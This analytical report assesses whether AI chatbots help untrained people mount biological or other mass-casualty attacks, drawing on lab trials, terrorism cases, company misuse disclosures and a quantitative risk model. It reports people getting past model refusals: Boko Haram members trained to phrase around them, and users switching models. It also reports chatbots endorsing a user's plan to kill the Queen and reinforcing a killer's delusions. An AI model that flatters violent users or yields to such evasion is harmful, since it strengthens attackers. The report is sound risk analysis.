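Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which beginners used 2026 models. The Hong trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has changed a great deal since. Righetti notes that four leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He proposes running similar trials about every six months.

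The few studies with newer models did not involve laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which 20 people used either Reflection's model Beam or Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The median score was zero in both groups. Because both groups had AI, the trial can't show whether either model was better than the internet.

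Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview found a larger effect. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the model's system card, gives average scores on a virology exercise of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people who used the model as an agent that could carry out many steps on its own. The work of people using Mythos Preview still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. If any one of those failures would ruin a real attempt, a plan with four is not much more useful than a plan with six, but a model that removed the last few could make a sudden difference.

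Models have continued to improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, with Mythos Preview scoring about 57%. Forecasters nevertheless expected little change in the laboratory. After learning the 2025 results, the people surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of AI users would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts deserve little weight, because the same people had been badly wrong a few months earlier and may have just moved their estimates toward the 2025 result. Parry and colleagues also note that AI test scores have tended to rise faster than forecast.

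Laboratory robots could also reduce the bench skill a person needs. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which scripts written by an AI model directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. The person would still need access to such equipment, and the firms that own it might notice what they were doing.

### How volunteers differ from attackers

The volunteers in these studies did not want to hurt anybody, and no ethics board would approve a trial that recruited people who did. People who might attempt mass killing, perhaps ten in a million, may respond to AI help differently from a sample of Boston undergraduates. Amodei worries about someone who lacks discipline, whereas the laboratory participants attended 37 of 39 sessions on average.

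Participants also earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing the protocol, which gave them good reason to keep coming. About 84% attended at least 35 sessions over the eight weeks, whereas on Righetti's perseverance curve only about half of would-be attackers are still working after two months. Applying his curve would lower both groups' success rates, but it would change the uplift only if AI affected who gave up.

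The two studies offer a little evidence about AI's effect on morale. Hong and colleagues found that both groups reported similar effort and frustration. In the Scale AI study, AI users' answers showed more confidence but also more frustration. Neither finding suggests that the 2025 models would have done much for an attacker's morale.

The laboratory trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants didn't have to buy anything suspicious, build a laboratory, hide from neighbours, handle anything dangerous or risk arrest. They also didn't have to get past the models' safeguards, though these may have been a small obstacle in 2025, since 89.6% of the AI users in the Scale AI study gave no sign of having difficulty with them.

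Other features made success harder. The 39 four-hour sessions total 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. The rules forbade studying at home, and participants couldn't ask a friend or post a question on a forum. A determined attacker could take a year, learn how to get better answers from AI, and look for a helper. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

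### What would show that the skill gap had closed

AI would have closed the skill gap if beginners using it completed the whole job about as often as trained biologists without it, given the same time and equipment. The Hong trial had no group of trained biologists, so the rate beginners would have to reach is unknown. If trained people completed the three tasks 80% of the time, a rise among beginners from 5% to 20% would be very large by the standards of the 2025 trial but would still leave most of the gap.

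Righetti gives a 15-percentage-point uplift as an example of a future result whose implications would be easier to judge now that a baseline exists. A trial as large as the first would probably detect an effect of that size, but detecting a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, would take roughly 250 people in each group. The strongest trial would also require participants to find their own materials and connect the tasks into one project, and a second laboratory would repeat it.

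Forecasters don't think a large gain in success from AI would raise the risk of an outbreak in proportion, presumably because most of them expect other obstacles to remain. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a trial in which 25% of AI users succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

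The danger could still grow long before beginners using AI matched experts, because so few of the people who want to kill are experts. In the hypothetical million people, willing people without the skill outnumber willing people with it by about 1,000 to one if the two traits are independent. Beginners as a group would then be as dangerous as experts if each had a thousandth of an expert's chance of success, or a hundredth if only one willing beginner in ten would persist as long as an expert. A trial with 77 people using AI could not detect success rates that low. Even if nobody in it succeeded, the true rate could still be almost 4%.

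## Who has used AI systems for violent or weapons-related ends

Evidence about who asks chatbots for help with killing comes from records of real use, which now include police investigations, interviews with former fighters and disclosures by AI companies. People who clearly wanted to kill have used chatbots to plan attacks and research bombs. The people who sought help with dangerous viruses were working scientists, and there is no public proof that any of them meant harm. No public case seems to involve an untrained person who was intent on causing mass death and used AI to pursue a contagious disease.

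### Attacks and plots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself in the driver's seat before it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful acts. Livelsberger had years of military training, so he was not a novice. He left notes describing the explosion as a wake-up call to the country, and it isn't clear that he wanted to kill many people.

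Guy Edward Bartkus came closer to the motive that Bostrom attributes to his "apocalyptic residual", because he objected to human beings being born. In May 2025 he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself and injuring four others. According to an FBI affidavit, he had used an AI chat program to research how to make a powerful explosion. The FBI also alleged that a man who shared his beliefs had sent him a large quantity of explosive material and experimented with him in Bartkus's garage. Because Bartkus allegedly had this help, it is impossible to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

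Two cases from 2026 rest on investigators' allegations. In May, French police arrested a 27-year-old Tunisian man over a suspected plot to attack a museum or a Jewish site in Paris, and investigators said AI had helped him plan it, according to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*. In late August, Montreal police arrested a teenager they suspected of planning a school attack for ideological reasons and alleged that he had used AI in the planning, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026).

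The doctor arrested in Gujarat in 2025 with material for making ricin comes closest to being a trained person who used AI for a biological plot. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising an analysis in the *Guardian*, reports that he and the other suspects had asked chatbots and AI search tools questions, allegedly to learn how to make the poison. It is unclear whether the answers helped, but if he needed them, his medical degree had not taught him what the plot required.

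In each of these cases, investigators established or alleged that a suspect used AI. They did not establish uplift, meaning that AI made the suspect more capable, which would require knowing what the suspect could have done with a search engine. As more people use chatbots to look things up, chatbots will appear in more plots whether or not they help the attackers. If half of all adults use one regularly, about half of would-be attackers will too.

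### What MI5 reports

Britain's security service, MI5, sees many plots that never reach a court. In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, said the service had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him as giving the "greatest weight" to AI's potential to change the stakes of existing or new biological weapons. He called this form of misuse "not yet realised".

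He described the danger in much the same terms as Amodei. Answering questions after the speech, he said many terrorists of the past 25 years would very much have liked a chemical, biological or radiological weapon but had not found one easy to obtain. One of his concerns was that relatively unsophisticated people might gain capability if AI safeguards failed. His remark about what terrorists want is evidence against the view that attackers simply prefer proven weapons, though people can want such a weapon without being willing to spend a year on it.

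McCallum had made similar remarks a year earlier, in an October 2025 speech. Counter Terror Business reports that he described would-be terrorists trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance. He also said that MI5 was now investigating mostly individuals and small groups, and that one in five of the previous year's 232 terrorism arrests had been of children under 17. Suspects that young have no scientific training, so Amodei's argument concerns people like them. But McCallum spoke of attempts to use AI, and outsiders can't check how often it helped. MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities", as quoted in CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026).

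### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of AI use by people known to kill comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, had studied the jihadist group Boko Haram for almost a decade. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in the north-east of the country, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Her study, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, takes its title from one of the interviews and was published on 10 July 2026.

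The former members said that the group began using chatbots in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Instructors from Iraq, Afghanistan, North Africa and elsewhere taught members how to phrase questions and get round refusals. Both of the group's main factions then set up specialist AI units with their own subscriptions. Fighters sent these units questions such as how to use captured weapons, improve explosives carried by drones, or plan a raid. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* quotes a man who said that the group used to send 200 fighters and lose 60 of them, and that it had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense.

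This group has strong intent, long experience of violence and little technical education. An AI unit gives it something like the specialists Aum Shinrikyo depended on, without the years of recruiting. Ordinary fighters also don't need to be good at using AI themselves, whereas lack of that skill was one of the things that held back the volunteers in the laboratory trial. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who gave Juelich another reason for the tool's appeal: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If he is right, AI can replace some of the dangerous practice that deters people from making weapons.

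The interviews are weaker evidence of how much AI improved the group's attacks. The interviewees had left the group and were relying on memory, and Juelich could speak only to people who trusted her. One of them told her that the group had never failed to get an answer and believed AI "knows everything", which is evidence of the group's trust in the answers but not of their accuracy. The man who praised smaller raids was describing fewer deaths among fighters, and the raids may or may not have killed more victims. Modern Ghana dates the most recent interviews to mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner reports that they continued into 2026. If the earlier date is right, the interviews describe models that are now well out of date.

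According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Juelich found that the group's use of AI remained conventional, although some former members said it had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that specialists largely agree AI is more likely to make existing types of attack more effective than to produce new ones. That matches terrorists' long-standing preference for weapons they know. It is still unclear what a group like this would do if a more ambitious weapon came within reach, since it would already have a unit for consulting AI and be used to doing so.

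### Weapons engineers and virologists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Six concerned conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the four that involved designing weapons, the people already had the expertise and hardware, and they used Claude mainly to write software and documents faster.

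The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range above 2,000 kilometres, and another family of missiles. It used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, assigning one to write code, another to do research and another to check the results. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. In Russia, a small team, probably freelancers, tried to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets. Anthropic traced nine accounts to the team, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

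These engineers had the skill to build weapons that kill and intended to do so, but they match neither the contented expert nor the disturbed loner Amodei describes. Building weapons was all or part of their job, and their careers gave them no reason to hold back, since they were apparently working for armed forces or hoping to.

Anthropic's five biological cases are harder to interpret. The table gives the facts that the company disclosed and its reasons for concern.

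| Work on which Claude helped, or on which a user sought its help | Affiliation | Stated purpose | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application for altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread | Apparently civilian researchers, with the work planned at a military institute | Identifying mutations that change how the virus behaves | The work could make the virus more harmful, and later documents suggest that it went beyond a proposal |
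| Planning and analysis of experiments on bird flu in mammals | A credible institution in a country where Anthropic offers no service | Understanding adaptation to mammals and severe disease | The group probably had physical access to the virus |
| Grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | Understanding how the viruses evade immunity, with a focus on weakening them | The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus |
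| Catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them | A state-supported programme | New painkillers and other drugs | Some of the compounds could paralyse |
| Computer redesign of several toxins | A national research programme | Largely medical | The researcher told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports |

The affiliations and requests come from what the users typed, but any hostile purpose is an inference. Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld names and countries partly because it was unsure of the users' aims. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models to develop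 biological weapons, which Anthropic never claimed.

Anthropic treats the users' efforts to hide as a warning sign. The users disguised their location, and in the chikungunya case a platform serving dozens of life scientists used a rival company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. But a scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to disguise their location to use Claude, whether they are studying a vaccine or a weapon. The deliberately vague progress reports are more suspicious, though a scientist may also hide details from a foreign company to protect unpublished work or state secrets.

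The scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic cites the example of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme, in which most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. In a programme like that, only a few officials intend to kill, so asking how many virologists want to would miss the danger. The five cases are also not evidence that skilled people are more inclined to mass murder than others, because nobody has established that any of the scientists had that inclination.

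For the bird flu work, Anthropic's safeguards confined the user to two of its weaker Claude models, and the company judges that their help was mostly clerical. For the orthopoxvirus work, the stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted the entire funding application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. That saves an expert perhaps weeks of writing, but making a virus takes far more than a funding application. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks that models like Claude have so far had a fairly limited effect on biological risk, according to Enikos's summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London is more worried about users like these than about novices. She told the *Guardian* that AI amplifies the expertise people already have rather than removing the need for it.

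Outsiders cannot check any of these claims because Anthropic withheld the details that would identify the laboratories. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the company publishes claims nobody can verify. The complaint about the evidence is fair, but naming scientists who may be innocent would have been worse.

### Cybercrime

The clearest gains that AI developers report for people with little skill are in cybercrime. In August 2025, Anthropic described a seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, who seemed unable to write or repair its essential parts without Claude. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its examples is a French-speaking activist who, working alone in the spring of 2026, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks.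 Claude helped the activist develop a way to exploit an undocumented weakness in common website software, and the method worked against at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform.

Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, often gave an AI a general goal and left it to work out an unfamiliar system. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

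It is less clear how unskilled these people were. The activist had built specialised scanning software, and a Chinese-speaking group in the same disclosure included two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. Anthropic warns that an attack's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it, so it is hard to tell whether AI made a beginner competent or sped up someone already competent.

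Even if many of them were beginners, their success is limited evidence about mass killing because they were motivated by profit, and far more people want money than want mass death. Suppose that in a country of 10 million adults, one in 1,000 would commit a serious crime online for money and one in 100,000 wants mass harm. If AI made a random one in 1,000 adults capable of each kind of attack, the country would have about ten willing and capable online criminals, but only a one in ten chance of having a single willing and capable mass killer.

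Cybercriminals also learn faster than people trying to make pathogens. A hacker loses little when an attempt fails, sees the failure at once, and can try again within minutes. Successful hacks fund further attempts, so fewer people give up than would during a year of unpaid laboratory work. An AI system can also carry out much of a hack itself, whereas it can only advise a person who is handling cells. Cybercrime is therefore good evidence that AI can remove a skill barrier when the whole task takes place on a computer, but weak evidence about pathogens, at least until robots do more of the laboratory work.

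The activist is a better comparison than the thieves for people who might attempt mass killing, because politics rather than money seems to have driven the campaign. But many people who would steal a party's records would never consider murder.

### When a chatbot strengthens the motive

The argument that AI supplies missing skill is based on a fixed number of people who intend mass harm. If chatbots also drew people towards violence, that number would rise, and the two effects would multiply. In the earlier example of a million people, AI brought the expected overlap between willing and capable people to one person. If chatbots also raised the number of willing people from ten to eleven, the expected overlap would rise to 1.1. Raising the number of capable people from 100,000 to 110,000 would have the same effect.

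The best-documented case of a chatbot encouraging an attacker predates ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he told it he planned to assassinate the Queen, it replied that this was very wise. In 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, but it did not give him the idea. He had joined the app only about three weeks before the break-in, and prosecutors said he had earlier applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family.

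In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his paranoid beliefs over months of conversation, including that she was part of a plot against him. Even if the allegation is true, the chatbot reinforced a delusion about one person, which is very different from a settled wish to kill thousands.

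Both men were seriously disturbed, and people in that state are probably among the least likely to finish a long technical project. If chatbots mainly affect people like them, there would be more quick, simple attacks and hardly any more biological ones. More seriously, a chatbot could reinforce a grievance in someone who already has the training, such as Ivins, whose mental health was getting worse by the government's account. An assistant might have made him worse by agreeing with everything he said, or helped by urging him to see a doctor. Nobody has measured which effect is more common, or whether either is large enough to change the number of attacks.

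AI can also change motives by helping recruiters. McCallum said in his October speech that it can produce radicalising material tailored to the individual. Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026) argues that he dealt only superficially with a related problem, the online echo chambers that algorithms create. DW reports that Moonshot, a counter-extremism organisation unrelated to the Chinese AI company of that name, has found extremists on Telegram sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

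A fraud in Anthropic's disclosure suggests how many people a terrorist recruiter could in principle reach with AI. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters on dating apps, which talked with at least 25,000 people who believed the characters were human. Persuading a lonely person to buy credits on an app is much easier than persuading them to commit murder, but a recruiter would need only a few successes.

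### What the records leave out

A company can monitor only its own users, and people who meet a refusal can go elsewhere. The platform in the chikungunya case automatically went elsewhere after a refusal, and its operator returned within days of being banned. Some users also run models on their own machines, where no provider can see them. Anthropic found one Chinese weapons researcher using such a model alongside Claude. It also describes a consultant who used Claude to help build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so closing the consultant's account did not stop it. An attacker who used only a private model would leave no record with any company. Careful and technically able people are the most likely to do this, so companies' records probably underrepresent them.

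Companies also tend to find the kinds of users they look for. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search could only turn up people connected with states. The company also closed several of the biology accounts because their owners were in countries where it offers no service, a rule that someone acting alone in the United States or Britain would not have broken by asking about the same virus.

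Untrained people are also easier to catch. Anthropic observes that openly stating a wish to cause harm is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, and it designed its biological safeguards mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. If many novices were trying, the company should have noticed some of them. But its account of biological misuse gives no count of untrained people whose requests it blocked, and it chose its published cases because they were notable or new, which leaves out crude requests that it refused. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, since it would include curious students, novelists and people testing the safeguards.

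A company can also notice that a user is violent without recognising that they will go on to kill. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account for violent content but decided that it did not meet the threshold for telling the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The decision looks like an obvious mistake now, but reporting every user who writes about violence would give the police an enormous number of reports about harmless people.

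The lack of a published case of a novice seeking a pathogen is therefore only modest evidence that such people are rare. Suppose 20 untrained people a year seriously sought AI help with a contagious weapon, a quarter of them used AI from the one company that publishes such cases, and the company detected and published one in ten of those. The expected number of published cases would be 0.5 a year, with about a 60% chance of none.

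## Expert estimates of intent, skill and the chance of an attack

Police files and company disclosures can't show how many people would try to start an epidemic if AI made it easier, so any estimate has to combine limited data with judgement. The most detailed estimate comes from Righetti's risk model, which also supplied the perseverance curve. He estimates that the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic is about 0.15% a year, and that it would rise to about 1% if AI systems crossed two capability thresholds.

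Righetti's model covers individuals and groups of up to five people who work on a contagious virus without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. It defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. It excludes groups as large as Aum Shinrikyo, and it excludes anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. He therefore suggests reading his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

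### Six estimates multiplied together

Righetti divides potential attackers worldwide into three groups: people with a laboratory-based PhD in biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. For each group he estimates how many people could afford the equipment, what share could make a known virus in a proper laboratory, what share of those would also succeed outside one, and how many per million start trying each year. He multiplies the four figures for each group and adds the results. He then multiplies the total by the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic and by the number of deaths that would follow.

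The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about the chance of laboratory success. Some thought that even a biology PhD would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their own specialism, while others thought most novices could manage with online help. Righetti also cites Rose and colleagues (2024), who asked 12 experts and estimated a 55–75% chance of success for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. A forecasting survey implied about 11% for biology PhDs and 1% for science graduates, after allowing for people who give up. Righetti settled on 20% and 1%.

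Success outside the laboratory means getting materials, setting up a workplace, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. His comparisons range from 6%, the share of plots against US presidents since the Second World War that injured the target, to 78%, the share of 23 elaborate heists that succeeded. He put the chance of success at about two thirds for PhDs and between a quarter and a third for the others. He set these figures higher than the evidence on ordinary novices suggests, because someone who had already made a virus would probably be unusually capable. His summary table labels them as the share "caught or stopped", but his calculation uses them as success rates.

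He puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at about 20%. He multiplies a 40% chance that any known design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads, which gives 16%, and rounds up. He takes the average death toll, 2.5 million, from records of natural epidemics.

Righetti defines both thresholds by test results. An AI system crosses the "Lab Coach" threshold if it enables an extra ten in every 100 science graduates in a randomised trial to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It crosses the "Ops Coach" threshold if graduates using it write attack plans that a panel of security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. No published trial has shown a laboratory gain of ten percentage points, and Hong and colleagues found no gain in completion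 on their easier set of tasks.

The table gives his inputs before and after AI crosses both thresholds. The last three rows follow from multiplying them.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside it | 67% | 33% | 33% |
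| Start trying each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable people | 20,100 → 40,200 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |
| Capable people who try, per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |
| Share of the risk | 70% → 18% | 23% → 63% | 8% → 19% |

Before AI help, the groups together make 0.0087 capable attempts a year, or one every 115 years. With AI help, they make 0.069 a year, or one every 15 years. If each attempt has a one in five chance of causing an epidemic, the annual risk of an epidemic rises from 0.17% to 1.4%.

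Biology PhDs make up fewer than one in 1,000 of the people in the model but account for about 70% of the risk before uplift. They are ten times as likely as science graduates to try, 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and twice as likely to succeed outside it. Uplift doubles the risk from PhDs but increases the risk from science graduates 22-fold, so graduates then account for about 63% of the total.

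### Why the simulated figures are different

These totals are somewhat higher than Righetti's headline figures of 0.15% and 1.05%, which are medians from 100,000 simulations. Each simulation drew a value for every input from a wide range with a long tail of high values, so the median need not equal the product of the single best guesses. His tables also give different values for two inputs. Elsewhere in his report, laboratory success for everyone else is 0.05% before AI, not 0.1%, and success outside the laboratory is 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other groups. With those values, the totals are 0.15% and 1.1%, very close to his medians.

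The difference is larger for deaths. Multiplying 0.17% and 1.4% by 2.5 million gives about 4,300 and 34,000 deaths a year, but he reports 2,000 and 14,000. His range for deaths in an epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If it follows the lognormal curve he uses for most quantities, 2.5 million is near the mean, but the median is one million. Using the median gives about 1,700 and 14,000.

Righetti calls the 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths", but they are medians. An expected value is a mean, which for such a lopsided distribution is well above the median. If the simulated results are also roughly lognormal, the mean is about four times the median, or around 8,000 deaths a year before uplift and nearly 60,000 after. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. A government weighing the cost of safeguards against the deaths they might prevent would want to use the mean,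 which on these assumptions makes the benefit about four times as large.

The "Ops Coach" threshold adds nothing to the result because Righetti keeps the chance of success outside the laboratory the same. Righetti reasons that AI would help with planning, but that the newly capable people would be less exceptional than those who succeed unaided, so the two effects would roughly cancel out. The whole increase comes from better laboratory work and more people trying.

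### The assumed rate of trying

Righetti counts someone as trying if they put in at least a month of effort. His rate therefore combines wanting to kill on a large scale, choosing a virus, and starting work on it. He assumes that biology PhDs try ten times as often as science graduates and 30 times as often as everyone else. This assumption contradicts the usual claim if that claim is about attempts with a virus, but not if it is about the wish to kill, as in Amodei's version.

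Righetti gives three reasons for the higher rate among PhDs: they know the option exists, they are more likely to succeed and so have more reason to try, and Bruce Ivins, whom the US government blames for the anthrax letters, was a microbiologist. The first two are plausible, but Ivins is a weak example because the model excludes anthrax and he may not have wanted to kill many people.

The table shows the main evidence Righetti used to set the rates, converted to attempts per million people per year.

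| Evidence | Rate per million per year | Righetti's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pursuit of biological agents other than toxins, by science graduates | 0.01 | About right |
| Plots to kill a US president, in his main text | 0.1 | About right |
| The same plots, in his appendix | 0.0025 | About right |
| Airline pilots who crashed deliberately | 0.33 | More than ten times too high |
| US public mass shootings | 0.015 | More than ten times too high |
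| Americans whose beliefs might justify an epidemic, times the share of extremists who act | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Too low |
| Forecasting survey, for biology PhDs | 1 to 100 | Too high |
| Forecasting survey, for science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Too high |

Righetti's main text and appendix give conflicting rates for presidential plots. Wikipedia lists 32 such plots since the war, which the appendix correctly converts to one plot for every 400 million adults per year. The main text mistakenly gives 32 plots per 400 million, or about 0.1 per million, which is roughly 30 times too high. The appendix also ends by estimating the chance that a given person seriously pursues an epidemic at one in a billion per year, or 0.001 per million, whereas the model uses 0.03 per million for science graduates. Righetti doesn't explain this 30-fold gap, though the appendix may reflect an earlier draft.

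His final rates are also high next to some of his own comparisons. He thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than deliberate crashes by pilots, yet his rate for PhDs, 0.3, is almost the same as the pilots' rate. His rate for science graduates is twice the rate of public mass shootings among American adults. This compares attempts with completed massacres, and many people must plan a shooting and never carry it out, but planning one takes much less than a month of laboratory work.

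As another check, applying the rates to everyone in each group, capable or not, gives 0.045 attempts a year by biology PhDs, 0.6 by science graduates and two by everyone else, or about 85 attempts between 1993 and 2024. The database behind the first row of the table records only 13 cases in that period in which people pursued biological agents other than toxins, not all of them viruses. Several of the experts Righetti interviewed thought an attempt at epidemic terrorism might be a "once-in-a-generation" event, whereas his rates give more than two a year.

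He reasonably replies that public records miss many attempts, partly because US law enforcement agencies don't have to report the plots they foil. The United States has had only about eight public ricin incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If the public record misses attempts with viruses to the same degree, 85 attempts would not be surprising. But when hidden cases might outnumber public ones by 30 to one, the public ones can hardly confirm or refute any rate.

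Righetti has no data to support doubling the rate of attempts after uplift. He reasons that more people would try if they knew AI had made success much more likely. He leaves the PhDs' rate of attempts unchanged, although he also doubles their chance of success in the laboratory. The doubled rate of attempts accounts for nearly half of the total increase in risk.

The rate may also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that media coverage can prompt imitation. However, the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda. His 90% range for the rate among science graduates is 0.003 to 0.3 per million, and even the top of this range would be too low if there were a wave of imitators.

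### What other experts and forecasters estimated

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to review the model in March and April 2025. The specialists included Gary Ackerman, who has studied terrorist incidents involving unconventional weapons, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written sceptically about biological threats. Each reviewer gave a range for every input and then an overall estimate, which could differ from what the inputs implied.

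| Annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker | Before uplift | After uplift | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 times |
| All 11 reviewers, median | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 times |
| Six specialists, median | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 times |

The specialists expected a smaller rise than Righetti did, mainly because they thought AI would enable fewer people to make a virus. Their median estimate of the number of people able to do so rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while his rose from 89,000 to 981,000. They mostly agreed on the rate at which people would try, though the superforecasters put it about three times higher for science graduates.

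The estimates behind these medians varied considerably, and on several inputs one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap another's. The groups' typical ranges were also wider for questions further from the data, increasing from about tenfold for the number of people able to make a virus to 100-fold for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000-fold for deaths.

The agreement between Righetti and the median reviewer is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had his draft, including his reasoning and numbers, before they gave their own estimates. He acknowledges the risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. The superforecasters had also taken part in the larger survey that he used to set several inputs, and the institute that ran it recommended them.

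That survey is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. It covered 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The main question, described in the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, was the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming that AI systems had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

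The survey's fivefold rise is similar to Righetti's sevenfold one, but the two questions differ. The survey covered accidents, states and organised groups as well as lone attackers, which should raise its estimate, but it required ten times as many deaths, which should lower it. Its conditions also described what a model could do on a test, whereas Righetti's laboratory threshold requires a gain in what people can do. The Hong trial suggests that gains in what people can do can lag well behind models' test results.

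### How many Americans could do it

Olvera explains how Sharkey and Montague each estimated the number of Americans who could misuse a viral genome. Sharkey's estimate was 6,000 to 10,000 academics, and Montague's was 40 to 70 people. Sharkey assumed that about three quarters of academic biologists had the basic technical skills, that 20% to 30% had access to the right equipment, and that about a third could work out the method alone. He thought adding the private sector could multiply his total by 1.5 to three.

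Montague started from a broader group but cut it much further. He assumed that one person in ten knew how to complete the hardest technical step, that one laboratory in ten had the equipment, and that one person in 100 could use a laboratory unsupervised for the hundreds of days required. These assumptions leave one person in 10,000, so his total is about 150 times smaller than Sharkey's.

Most of the gap comes from Montague's last cut. Without it, his estimate would be 4,000 to 7,000 people, not far from Sharkey's count. Olvera reports that the two disagreed about the hardest technical step and about whether laboratory work at night would go unnoticed. Montague also multiplied his cuts as if they were independent, but people who know the hardest step probably tend to work in laboratories with the right equipment. If all of them did, his total would be 400 to 700.

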